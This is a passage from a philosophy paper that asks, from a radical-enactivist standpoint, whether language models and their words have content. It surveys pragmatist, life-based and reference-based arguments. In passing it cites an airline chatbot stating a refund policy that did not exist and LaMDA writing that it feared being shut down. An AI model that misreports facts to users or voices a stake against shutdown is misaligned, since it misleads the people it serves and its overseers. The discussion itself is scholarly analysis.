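Leighton thinks that language models are norm-sensitive but not at all norm-responsible. Being norm-sensitive means adjusting one's output in line with the norms of a practice. For example, if a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Eiffel Tower and explains that she meant Paris, Texas, the model corrects its answer to describe the Texan replica with a cowboy hat on top. Being norm-responsible means treating one's claims as commitments for which one can be held to account. A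 user can correct a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, but it may make the same mistake in a new conversation. In Leighton's view, writing out its reasoning or retrieving notes from earlier conversations does not help, because its past statements are just further input to the model, which has no stake in making them consistent. Leighton holds that the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the model.

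The example of the repeated mistake is weaker than it looks, because a person with severe amnesia might also repeat an error tomorrow and still stand by what she says today. Leighton is also not quite consistent about the gap, saying in one place that better training will not close it and in another that the analysis covers only current systems.

It is also unclear whether radical enactivists would demand norm-responsibility. Hutto and Myin do speak of people who "bind themselves" to standards, which sounds like norm-responsibility. But Leighton's version requires an agent to be aware of itself as subject to norms, and Hutto and Satne rejected a similar demand of Davidson's as too intellectual. They ask only that a child adjust to the norms of conversation and become acquainted with other points of view. Norm-sensitivity satisfies the first requirement and perhaps part of the second.

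Leighton, however, assumes that language models have no minds. In Leighton's account, their statements have content in the way that maps and inscriptions do, because people use them. A critic could therefore reply that the models take no part in the practice within which people use them.

### Practices without statements

Peter Wallis, a computer scientist who places his work within enactivism, comes closest to saying that models absorb practices themselves. In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026), he holds that language models "do" language rather than understand it, and that they capture a "cultural intelligence" contained in their training data.

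Wallis illustrates this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's story of a bricklayer who calls out "block!" or "slab!" to a child, who fetches the right one. At first the child need not know that "slab" refers to anything, because she has learned what to do when she hears it. If she also remembers the order in which things usually happen, she may bring a pyramid after the third block, because that is how the last few towers went. The bricklayer may think she has understood his plan, when she has only predicted the next step. Wallis suggests that language models predict the next step in human practices in much the same way. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Human Condition* (2024), connects this with Hutto's idea that we often perceive what other people are up to without reasoning about their beliefs. A child whose mother mentions homework can recognise the routine of having it checked and play her part.

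If Wallis is right, training on text can convey practices as well as words. But his companion paper, *LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis 2026), undermines the conclusion that models have content. It describes a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way through a maze by recalling what it did last time. The robot stores a token for each action, such as going west when it could also have gone east, and chooses its next action by continuing the sequence. Wallis says a statement made up of such tokens could not be true or false. He thinks language models work this way, and that someone would still have to teach them to use words to refer to things, as adults teach children. On this view, a system can absorb human practices and still lack content, which contradicts the third premise.

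Wallis's claim that tokens get their grounding from a system's own activities is convincing for the robot but much less so for a language model. The robot's tokens stand for things it does, whereas a language model's tokens are pieces of other people's sentences. Wallis himself says that language models lack the embedded side of being human. They have never picked up a slab or tasted glue, which is how he explains why one recommended putting glue on pizza.

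### Moving the argument into radical enactivism

Leighton, Gubelmann, and Arai and Tsugawa all argue from pragmatism, but none claims that language models have contentful thoughts. They discuss the meaning of words and statements, and Arai and Tsugawa explicitly remain neutral about mental content. A radical enactivist would want to know whether the model judges anything to be the case.

The two theories also have different starting points. A pragmatist can take an existing practice for granted and ask what words mean within it. But a pragmatist who wants to explain where content came from faces the essential tension, the problem named in the title of Heras-Escribano's *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content* (2025). Hutto and Satne (2015) concluded that the pragmatist approach, like its main rivals, is unsatisfactory on its own. Radical enactivists therefore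 add Ur-intentionality, so a model that meets a pragmatist's requirements meets only some of theirs.

A defender of language models can reply that radical enactivists introduced Ur-intentionality to explain how a learner without content could acquire a language. Pretraining already explains how a language model does so, and it doesn't require the model to follow a pointing finger or care about disapproval. If Ur-intentionality is a condition only because it solves a problem about human learners, then a learner that doesn't have the problem need not meet it.

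Hutto and Myin still hold that taking part in a practice requires cognition and that cognition entails intentionality, which creates a problem for this reply. A language model that takes part in our practices must then already be directed at things in some way. If it doesn't take part, their account gives no reason to expect it to have content. The defender could restrict these claims to living learners, or hold that a system can have content without ever having taken part, but either would change the theory.

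One could argue, with less change to radical enactivism, that training gives a model targets of its own, just as natural selection made flies the frog's target. Hutto already allows that learning within a lifetime can help determine what a creature is directed at. But pretraining rewards a network for predicting the next piece of text, so by the same reasoning a pretrained model would be directed at words. It would take a further argument to show that the model is directed at the things those words refer to, such as dogs.

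## The case that a system without a basic mind cannot have content

A critic of language models can also start from radical enactivism. On Hutto and Myin's account, practices produce content by working on creatures that already respond to the world, and it is hard to see what they could work on in a language model. The critic's argument has two premises:

1. Shared practices produce content by reshaping the responses of creatures that are already directed at things around them.
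2. A model that has learned only from text is not directed at things around it.

If content arises only when sociocultural practices reshape a basic mind, and a language model has no basic mind, then the model cannot get content from those practices. This is an inference from Hutto and Myin's views.

### What the practices work on

Hutto and Myin support the first premise in several places. The summary of *Radicalizing enactivism* describes minds with content as "built atop" basic minds. In their 2017 book, they write that practices involving public symbols scaffold "biologically inherited cognitive capacities". In a post about that book, they add that targeting things in the world "may be a necessary platform" for attitudes with content, though it is not enough by itself. The word "may" leaves open whether every possible thinker needs the platform or only creatures like us. *The Emergence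 of Ur-Intentionality* also puts directedness before social life in its outline of the theory.

Radical enactivists think that contentful thinking develops out of a basic mind, so "built atop" does not mean that it is a separate layer that could rest on some other foundation. Suppose a girl learns to write "5" when her teacher writes "3 + 2" on the board. She could already hold the chalk and make marks, and her lessons gradually turn some of her mark-making into arithmetic. Writing the 5 is how she gives the answer, so she does not have one mind that moves her hand and another that knows the sum. Hutto and Myin therefore say that content can arise "without changing the fundamental character of cognition". If thinking with content is a reshaped way of dealing with the world, a system that has no dealings with the world has nothing to reshape into such thinking.

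Besides removing a circularity, Ur-intentionality gives a learner something for her claims to be about. When the father says "no, that's a fox", he corrects a response his daughter is already making to the animal in front of them. Hutto and Myin likewise say that people who make claims respond to things by representing them as being a certain way, so a claim is a special kind of response to a thing. A text-only model that writes "that's a fox" is responding to other words.

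Ur-intentionality also connects the learner with her teachers. Hutto and Myin assume that people who join a practice are already disposed to respond to one another's expressive attitudes. The girl notices her father's frown and looks where he is looking. But when a rater dislikes a model's answer, the developers' software changes some of the model's parameters. And if Slors is right that directedness gives ascriptions of belief their objective basis, and the model lacks directedness, then "the model believes that Paris is in France" may be only a convenient way of talking.

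### Does text connect a model to the world?

A defender of contentful thought in language models could dispute the second premise by pointing out that people wrote about dogs because there were dogs. The model's numbers therefore reflect many facts about dogs, even though it has never encountered one. But Hutto and Myin would regard this as covariance. Tree rings also covary with their causes, and covariance alone does not make anything directed at its cause.

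Pretraining does not depend on dogs in the way that frogs depend on flies. The frogs would have died out if the flies had vanished, but pretraining would have worked equally well if dogs had never existed, provided that people had written the same sentences. The training text also includes a great deal about unicorns, and pretraining fits the model to those passages in exactly the same way as to the passages about dogs.

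This reasoning is strongest for a model that has learned only to predict text. When developers reward a model for writing a program that runs, or for completing a task with other software, its success depends on more than matching what people wrote. If such training could give a model targets outside its text, the second premise would be false of many current systems.

### The argument from life

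Other enactivists object to language models because they are not alive. These life-based enactivists hold that cognition and meaning require a living, self-maintaining body. Thompson calls biological autonomy, the capacity of a system to generate and sustain itself, one of the two pillars of enactivism, alongside its emphasis on embodied interaction. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so some things are good for it and others bad, whether or not anyone is observing it. It deals with its surroundings according to what matters to it, and enactivists call this sense-making.

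*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024) applies this view to language models in the most detail. It uses three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had earlier worked out with colleagues, and illustrates them with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium produces its own chemical parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, which satisfies the first condition, individuality. It must keep doing this to survive, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad. It therefore has norms of its own, which satisfies the second condition, normativity. The third condition, interactional asymmetry, requires an agent to be the source of what it does, and the bacterium satisfies this by moving itself towards the sugar. A hospital patient benefits when a nurse moves him, but the movement is not his action.

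For Barandiaran and Almendros, agency includes more than staying alive. A person's habits and projects also sustain one another, and she can have norms that come from them. A philosopher may struggle over a sentence because she wants to write good philosophy, even though her survival doesn't depend on it. Without this broader view of agency, the theory would explain little about most human conversation.

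They find that language models fail the condition of individuality because people and machines keep a model in existence, and nothing the model does helps to maintain it. It is even unclear what to count as the system. The text passing through the network changes each time, the network is a fixed set of operations, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

Models also fail the condition of normativity, since training reduces an error that the developers define, and the model is not at risk if it gets something wrong. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models do not realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them to look. They note elsewhere in the paper that developers build self-checking into models that reason at length before answering, so this evidence is now weak. Their main point still holds, since a model can check its work against a standard without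 caring whether the work meets it.

A child's standards for adding also come from other people, so the external origin of a model's standards cannot be the whole problem. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an agent can make external norms its own. On their view, the model has no concern of its own that could lead it to adopt such norms.

They are more willing to grant that models can meet the condition of interactional asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and afterwards keeps no trace of what it processed. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. Developers give models similar help by adding stored notes, planning and tools. A model can then write instructions that shape what it does next, which partly meets the condition.

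Barandiaran and Almendros think that people who dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability, overlook how much the models can do and how deeply they may change human life. They call a model an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton carries out complicated operations without supervision but does not set its own norms. This one can hold a conversation and give people access to what others have written, so they also call it a "library-that-talks".

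They distinguish an operation, which people define from outside, from an action, which an agent defines for itself. When a person and a model each summarise an article, they complete the same task, but the person performs an action and the model performs an operation. The model's text is "purpose-structured", because the people who wrote its training data had purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps it within limits that people can interpret and accept, but it is not purposeful. The user may still have a genuine experience of conversation, because people readily imagine a partner who isn't there.

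*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) develops this last point. Enactivists call it participatory sense-making when people make sense of something together and their interaction develops its own dynamics. This requires at least two autonomous agents, so talking with a chatbot does not qualify. *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) draws a similar contrast between models and people's precarious, embodied participation in language. Cuffari and colleagues call what happens with a chatbot "susceptive" sense-making, in which the user may have to do more of the meaning-making. A friend may tire of hearing about the same problem repeatedly, or start to worry, while a chatbot can keep up the same tone indefinitely. Cuffari and colleagues think people develop through this kind of friction.

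Disagreement about the facts matters more than a friend's weariness in the friction between speakers that Hutto and Satne described. Cuffari and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots provide some of this disagreement, for instance by arguing with people who believe the earth is flat.

### The case of a robot

Life-based enactivists and the critic who appeals to basic minds can agree about language models and still disagree about other machines. They might disagree, for example, about a robot that learns to pick up mugs by trial and error. Its engineers keep the changes that help it grasp mugs and discard the rest. After many thousands of attempts, it can find a mug on a cluttered table and adjust its grip when the mug slips. Its owners charge it, repair it and decide what it is for.

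The robot has its present abilities because its past responses to mugs succeeded. The reasoning that makes flies the frog's target also makes mugs the robot's target. If selection and learning are all that Ur-intentionality needs, the robot has it, and a practice could build content on it. But a life-based enactivist would say that nothing is at stake for the robot, because its failures lose money for its owners but don't leave it hungry.

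In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while a program's goals always come from outside, even if the program controls a robot. Thompson, however, allows that a robot may someday be autonomous. Such a robot would presumably have to maintain itself, so better cameras and hands would not be enough. Barandiaran and Almendros expect robotic bodies to improve models' skills considerably, but they distinguish a body that senses and acts from one that is alive. They say that a model that merely takes in images has turned from a library into a "media-library", because it does not move around and see how things change as a result.

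The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. Suppose that chemists assemble a living cell from scratch, and it starts to maintain itself and swim towards sugar. It is autonomous from that moment, although it has no ancestors and has not had time to learn. Life-based enactivists can count it as a sense-maker at once, but on an account based on selection and learning, it has no targets yet.

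Hutto and Myin may be less willing to include the robot than this suggests. Critics might suspect that Ur-intentionality without content is just a reflex, and Hutto and Myin answer that there is room between reflexes and representation for "living, adaptive agents". They also speak of biological functions, which a robot has only in an extended sense. But they use selection and learning to explain why the frog targets the fly. If they want to exclude the robot because it is not alive, they need to say what life adds. Thompson complains that they do not consider the life-based enactivists' arguments that selection is insufficient.

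Kiverstein and Rietveld's account could fill this gap. They would replace Ur-intentionality with "skilled intentionality", a creature's responsiveness to the possibilities for action that matter to it. Their example is a tick, which hangs from a branch until it smells an acid found on mammals' skin, then drops, runs about in the fur until it detects heat, and burrows in. These few features of the woodland mean something to the tick because of how it lives. Kiverstein and Rietveld trace an animal's ways of acting to its needs and concerns, including its drive to maintain itself. A radical enactivist who accepted this would have a reason to exclude the robot, but would also be much closer to life-based enactivism.

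Radical enactivists cannot borrow the life-based argument as it stands, because it concerns sense-making rather than content. On the life-based view, a bacterium makes sense of sugar even though nothing it does is true or false. Showing that language models do no sense-making therefore does not show that they have no content. An enactivist must also argue that only a creature with something at stake can make a claim. Many life-based enactivists would accept that step, but Hutto and Myin deny that a bacterium creates meaning, so they would need a different reason to accept it.

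### Froese's dilemma

Language models use language very well, which is a difficulty for both the critic's argument and the life-based argument. Tom Froese points out in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* that embodied and enactive theorists had long thought only something with a living being's perspective could do this. He concludes that they must accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body or that competent use of language does not require sense-making.

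Froese is responding to a 2024 chapter by Frank, Thompson and Gleiser, who hold that no AI system comes close to grasping what is relevant in a situation. If a woman says she has locked her keys in the car, for example, she wants to know how to get in, and the colour of the car is irrelevant. Older programs were notoriously bad at this kind of common sense. Jaeger also listed common sense and ambiguity among what algorithms cannot deal with. Froese replies that language models have in practice overcome the common-sense knowledge problem. Theorists who relied on AI's failures to show that it is mindless have therefore lost much of their evidence.

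Froese chooses to accept language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a form of embodiment that depends on technology. He had taken the opposing side in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, written with Durt and Fuchs. He now rejects the view that models make no sense of anything because, if a system with no lived experience can talk this well, it is harder to maintain that human thought is bound up with lived experience.

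Barandiaran and Almendros show how an enactivist could accept that option while giving up less. They note that a model can organise words around mothers, mice or forests only because people's writing already does so. On this view, competent language did require sense-making, but the writers supplied it. People may still need lived experience to talk, even if a machine can learn from the results without it. This reply is convincing when a model repeats common knowledge, but less so when it deals sensibly with a situation that nobody has written about, because the model must itself select which parts of people's writing are relevant.

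Radical enactivists must say either that language models have basic minds or that something can be linguistically competent without one. They could say that models have basic minds if they accepted that training can do for a model what natural selection did for the frog. But they would then have to give up the argument that models have nothing for practices to work on. They would also have to explain why a spam filter, which developers likewise adjust until it succeeds, does not have a basic mind, and how a language model is connected to dogs and not only to words.

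Radical enactivists can more easily say that linguistic competence does not require a basic mind. Hutto and Myin already believe that frogs and songbirds can do impressive things without content, so they could treat fluent conversation as another case. But this conflicts with Hutto and Satne's conclusion that learning a language is sufficient for content. To avoid the conflict, a radical enactivist must either restrict that conclusion to learners with basic minds or say that models have not really learned a language. If "really learning a language" just means learning it with a basic mind, the second reply assumes what the critic was trying to prove.

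Hutto and Myin deny that the frog has content because content would add nothing to the explanation of its success. This reasoning raises a further problem for denying content to language models. Suppose a model can make a statement, answer objections to it and withdraw it when the evidence changes, all without content. Someone could then argue that content adds nothing to the explanation of human conversation either, which would lead to the eliminativism that Hutto and Myin reject.

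Radical enactivists could reply that they never introduced content as an extra cause of what people say. Physics can explain how a player's hand moves a chess piece, but the move is checkmate because of the rules of the game. Similarly, a girl's words are a claim about a fox because of the practice she belongs to and her history of dealing with animals. This reply preserves content for humans, but they must still explain why a model's different history should matter if it uses the words equally well. Their best answer is that the girl can look at the fox again, whereas a text-only model can check what it said only against more text. That answer does not cover a model that can use a camera to look at the fox.

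## The view that the words have content but the model does not

Someone who thinks that language models have no thoughts still has to explain why people can learn from the text these models produce. For example, a user can learn where the Danube ends by reading a model's sentence "The Danube flows into the Black Sea." One explanation is that the sentence has content because it is a sentence of English, even though the model that produced it has no thoughts about rivers.

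### Sentences, assertions and thoughts

Content can belong to a sentence, to an act of asserting it, or to a thinker's state. "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" has content even in a grammar exercise, where nobody asserts it. If a teacher says it to her class, she makes an assertion, and if it is false she has misinformed them. She also believes it, and her belief would be true or false even if she had never said it. An actor can speak the sentence without asserting it, and a liar can assert it without believing it.

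Some hold that a language model produces sentences with content but has no states with content. Leighton holds a version of this view and compares a model's statements to maps and inscriptions. Defenders of the view often say the model's words have derived content, which is content that something has only because people use or interpret it in a certain way.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, trace the idea to the philosopher John Searle, though they reject it. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty", but the same sounds could have meant something else or nothing. Searle says that the sentence's meaning derives from French speakers, whereas a thirsty person's desire to drink is about drinking regardless of how anyone interprets it. They also quote the philosopher Emma Borg, who holds that models' outputs are meaningful although models lack this original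 kind of intentionality.

Radical enactivists can't accept Searle's distinction unchanged. They would say that thirst directs a creature at water without representing anything, so it has no content for people to pass on to their words. On their version, the words would have to get their content from a shared practice.

### How a model's words could refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the claim that the words have content. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

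Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one mistaken sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, and he could not tell the two men apart. His word still refers to Peano, because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, many people can't tell a beech from an elm, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", she is wrong, because her word refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

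Mandelkern and Linzen use these cases to answer the objection that a model receives only strings of symbols. The strings have a history that connects them with people and trees, and a speaker need not know that history for her words to refer. If a model belongs to the community that uses the name "Peano", then the name refers to Peano when the model uses it too.

They don't claim to have proved that a model belongs to a speech community. One objection is that a speaker must intend to use a word as her community does. They reply that a young child can intend this without being able to say anything about communities or reference, and they warn against demanding more of a model than of a child. They leave open whether models have even this simple intention. They also leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything with its words, so their argument does not settle whether it thinks.

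Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that he had joined our linguistic community. The example supports the claim that a speaker can refer to things he has never encountered. But Izzy is a living human being who wants to leave and exchanges messages with other people, so the example does not show that a system without a basic mind could do the same.

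In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that philosophers have been applying theories of mental content to language models when they should apply theories of linguistic content. Theories of mental content explain how something like a visual experience comes to be about the world. Grindrod accepts that a model that has only been pretrained fails their conditions, since pretraining would work just as well on an artificial language whose words stood for nothing. Theories of linguistic content explain how people use words meaningfully, which people can do by relying on a language that already exists. Grindrod thinks models can rely on it too.

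One such theory is Gareth Evans's, which distinguishes producers of a name from consumers. People who knew Aristotle were producers, because they could recognise him and add to what the community knew about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer, able to refer to Aristotle because they have picked up information that circulates with his name, even if some of it is false. On Grindrod's account, models are consumers of every name they use. As evidence, he cites early studies in which pretrained models did well at identifying whether a name in a text belonged to a person, a place or an organisation.

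Evans thought that using a name also requires a speaker to intend to take part in the practice of using it. Grindrod drops this requirement, which makes the theory easier for a model to satisfy.

Grindrod also uses Ruth Millikan's account of language. On this account, people keep using a word because it has an effect that benefits both speakers and hearers, which Millikan calls its stabilising function. The word's meaning depends on that history of use, not on what a particular speaker has in mind. A very simple program that chose each word by looking only at the previous one might also produce a sensible sentence. Grindrod thinks a language model differs because its training makes it sensitive to the reasons people had for using each word, so the word's function helps explain why the model produces it.

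Radical enactivists could adapt Evans's theory more easily than Millikan's. Millikan says that a statement has truth conditions because it performs its function by corresponding to a state of affairs, but Hutto and Myin deny that function and correspondence are enough for content. Evans relies instead on a practice that a community maintains.

Grindrod also argues that a system without beliefs or intentions could use words meaningfully in a non-derivative sense, which is a stronger claim than that models' words have derived content. A model's words depend on an existing language, as every other speaker's words do.

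### Patterns that already carry meaning

In *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs explain how a model could produce meaningful text without understanding it. They asked GPT-3, an early language model, a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic: had it had any strange or unfamiliar experiences? It replied that it had been more anxious and had had intrusive thoughts about the virus. A person might easily have written this reply, but it didn't describe anyone's actual anxiety.

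Their explanation starts with how people talk. Speakers often begin a sentence without knowing exactly how it will end. The first words limit what can follow, and familiar phrases help speakers work out what they think or feel. Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove that past hands have shaped and that now guides the next hand. A model moves the glove with no hand inside, by recombining patterns it has extracted from people's writing. The result makes sense to readers because those patterns already help people think and communicate.

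Durt and colleagues hold that meaning is more than patterns in text, because people use words while doing things together and writing preserves only part of that use. Readers fill in much of what is missing. They may also attribute the text to an author, so the paper distinguishes understanding a text from understanding it as somebody's utterance. For example, Google's model LaMDA wrote that it had a "very deep fear" of being shut down, a fear that computers in films and novels had expressed so often that it was already a cliché. Readers could understand the sentence without supposing that anything was afraid.

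The paper explains well how a system that has no experiences can produce fluent text. It is less useful for deciding whether a speaker thinks, because Durt and colleagues admit that people also repeat clichés mindlessly.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe language models' dependence on human writing using category theory, which represents a subject as objects connected by arrows. Their diagram has two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On the human route, she consults what people have written and interprets it. On the other, she prompts a model and interprets its output.

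For a given question h, P_human(h) is the set of claims that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that a user draws from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

An answer is sound if the sources would support every claim in it. An Air Canada chatbot gave an unsound answer when it described a refund policy that the airline did not have. A true answer can also be unsound. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot that is supposed to use only the shop's own documents would give an unsound answer if it correctly answered a question about computer programming.

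Floridi and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, have no direct experience of the world, and so avoid the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. The models use text written by people, whose words are already connected to things through perception, action and conversation. On this view, a model inherits the results of those connections without possessing them.

Gubelmann argues that models need no separate grounding because they can learn the norms of a practice. Floridi and colleagues reply that people can use a model within a practice without the model taking part in it. In training, a model does not consider whether a low score gives it a good reason to change its mind. They hold, as Leighton does, that people are responsible for what a model writes.

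The mathematics does not establish this reply. In the diagram, the arrow from a model's output to a claim represents the user's interpretation because Floridi and colleagues define it that way. Readers must interpret an encyclopaedia too, but that does not show that its authors meant nothing. The argument therefore depends on what Floridi and colleagues say about experience and responsibility. Their test also compares the model with human sources, not directly with the world, so a model that repeats a mistake shared by all the reliable sources would pass.

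Their distinction is still useful to radical enactivists. A bus timetable has content because of what passengers and drivers do with it, although the timetable does not take part in their practice. Radical enactivists could say the same of a model's sentences without crediting the model with thoughts.

### Could the outputs be meaningless?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny that even the words have content. They argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models have none.

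Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window and takes it for a flying animal. She says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false, because she meant the animal. If a model produced the sentence without intending either meaning, nothing would settle which meaning was correct.

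Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to words that are not ambiguous. Marks and sounds could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker must somehow latch on to the conventions of a particular one. She can do this without thinking about conventions. Sita has one concept for the animal called a bat and another for the sports equipment, and her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in the first concept leading her to speak. On this view, a reader who takes a model's sentence to be about an animal is pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning the reader finds in the sentence "ersatz", but accept that she can gain knowledge from it.

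They also reply to Mandelkern and Linzen that borrowing a word from a community requires an intention. Saul Kripke, who helped develop the theory that names refer through their history, said that the speaker must intend to keep the old reference. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor.

Other philosophers compare models to photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful pages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning because the machine preserves her text. A model writes new text, and its training does not depend on what the text it learned from meant. If people had written the same strings in a language where those strings meant different things, training would have produced the same model.

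That last argument weakens the comparison with copying, but it does not rule out reference through a community. If people had always used "Peano" as a name for Gödel, Luke would have sent the same message, but "Peano" would have referred to Gödel. A word's reference can therefore depend on its history even if a different history would have changed nothing in the speaker.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is relevant. This is true only of the first step. As Grindrod explains, the network then replaces the word's initial code with one that depends on the surrounding words, so it can process "bat" differently in a report about cricket than in one about caves. This removes one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that a model could have an intention, although it does not give the model an intention.

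Their argument works best for statements whose meaning depends on who is speaking. The "I" in GPT-3's answer to the survey should refer to someone who was anxious, and it is hard to say who. The sentence is still in English, and a reader knows what would make it true if a person had said it. One could therefore accept that a model asserts nothing, at least in such cases, and still deny that its words are as meaningless as the ants' trail, because the model produced those words as a result of how people use English, while the trail looks like English only by coincidence.

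Radical enactivists have another reason to resist the argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain what Sita's word means by appealing to a concept that already means the animal. Hutto and Myin could accept this explanation for an adult who has learned a language, but not for the first contentful speech.

### Calculators and language models

Hutto and colleagues come close to the view that the words have content but the model does not in their work on computation. They point out that a "computer" was originally a person who worked out sums by writing down symbols. People later built devices to help with this work. A person using an abacus moves the beads, while a person using a calculator presses keys and the mechanism does the rest. Hutto and colleagues hold that in both cases the materials did not compute anything before people put them to use. Even a machine that manipulates meaningless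 strings, they think, is not computing until people use the strings for some purpose.

A language model runs on computers, so this account applies to its calculations. If those calculations count as computation only because of human practices, they can't be an independent source of content. Radical enactivists therefore have to reject the argument that a model thinks simply because it performs the right computations. They can also accept that its outputs have content when people use them, since Hutto and colleagues say that statements of what a calculation yields are true or false.

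Hutto and colleagues' account does not commit them to saying that the model has no thoughts. They also deny that brains compute. When someone adds two numbers in her head, "it is the person that computes", and she depends on her brain to do it. So even if a part of a system does not compute or think on its own, the whole system might. A calculator is an easy case because nobody supposes it takes part in arithmetic as a pupil does. Whether a language model takes part in conversation is disputed, and their theory of computation does not settle it.

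The theory is controversial. Kuokkanen and Rusanen (2018), in *Making too many enemies*, criticise Hutto and Myin's case against the computational theory of mind, and *The enactive computational basis of cognition* (2021) opposes the attempt to reduce computing to cognition. But refuting the theory would not show that language models have content, because several rival theories allow a device to compute independently of its users without representing anything.

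### A child's first words

Comparing a model with a child makes it harder to defend the view that only the words have content. A child's first "dog" means what it does because English speakers use the word that way. On Hutto and Myin's account, she had no earlier contentful thoughts that could have given it meaning. If a model's words are not its own because their meaning comes from other people, the child's words do not seem to be her own either.

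Cappelen and Dever make a similar objection about adults. In their example, Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this because she has learned a language in which those words already had a meaning, so the content of her thought looks derived. They make a parallel argument about perception, whose content they trace to evolution, and conclude that models have as good a claim to intrinsic intentionality as people do. Hutto and Myin would reject the argument about perception, since they deny that basic perception has content. But the quark example fits their own theory, on which all content depends on shared practices, so they can't distinguish people from models by whether their content is derived.

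Hutto and Myin cannot appeal to the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, because a child would then need contentful concepts before her first word, which is the circularity they set out to avoid. Responsibility, which Floridi and colleagues emphasise, does not help them either, because a two-year-old who calls a fox a dog is wrong even though she can hardly defend what she says.

Evans's distinction between producers and consumers is more promising, if one extends it from names to words like "dog". The girl soon becomes a producer of "dog", because she can recognise a dog and tell her father that there is one in the garden. A text-only model can't do this. But she remains a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and her thoughts about Aristotle are still hers. One could reply that being a producer of some words makes her a speaker, who can then make other words her own. This reply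 goes beyond Grindrod, who regards consumers as full users of a name.

Radical enactivists can answer differently. The girl's community supplied the meaning of "dog", but it did so by reshaping responses to dogs that she already had. This fits what Hutto and colleagues say about arithmetic: the surrounding practices make it true that a child is adding in base ten and not in base thirteen, but she still does the adding.

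This answer explains how the child's words can be her own, but it relies on her basic mind. Someone who doubts that content requires a basic mind would want another reason to accept that the model's words are not its own.

The answer also suggests that a child's words become hers gradually. When she first says "dog", she may only be repeating a sound that her parents treat as a remark about the animal in front of her. Her word would then have content only because they interpret it that way. If so, derived content would be an early stage in learning to speak, and a defender of the view would have to explain why a model could not move beyond it as people keep correcting what it writes.

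## Critics who reject the division between basic and contentful minds

Most of the arguments about language models so far assume Hutto and Myin's division between basic minds and minds with content. Some philosophers reject the division because they think many animals have content without language. Others think human language is much more like animal behaviour than the division suggests, or doubt that anyone can explain how a creature gets from a basic mind to one with content.

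### Content before language

If you look at a dinner plate from an angle, its image on your retina is an oval, yet the plate looks round. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. *Being clear on content* (Coelho Mollo, 2015) adopts Tyler Burge's view that an animal with perceptual constancy responds to more than the stimulation of its sense organs. It perceives things around it as having certain properties, and it can be wrong about them. Natural selection could have produced such perception even in animals that live alone and share no practices.

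Coelho Mollo accepts part of Hutto and Satne's account. Some bacteria contain tiny structures that respond to the earth's magnetic field, which usually leads the bacteria away from toxic surroundings. Philosophers have debated what these structures represent. Coelho Mollo thinks they represent nothing and that Ur-intentionality is the right description of the bacteria.

But he thinks Hutto and Satne leave out everything between bacteria and people with beliefs. A rat may find its way with an inner map, which would be inaccurate if it showed a passage where there is a wall. Some developmental psychologists also hold that infants are born with ways of representing objects, numbers and agents. The map and the infants' representations can be accurate or inaccurate, so they have content in Hutto and Myin's own sense, even though they aren't full beliefs. On this view, shared practices might still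 explain beliefs, while evolution explains the content of perception and maps.

Hutto and Myin reply that perceptual constancy is not enough for content, and Coelho Mollo concedes that his objection has no force against someone who already accepts radical enactivism. He argues that this makes Hutto and Satne's proposal harder for rival theorists to accept than it looks. Hutto and Satne invited them to work together on the origins of content, but they could join only by giving up representational explanations of perception, memory and planning. He also found that radical enactivists had explained these abilities in much less detail than their rivals.

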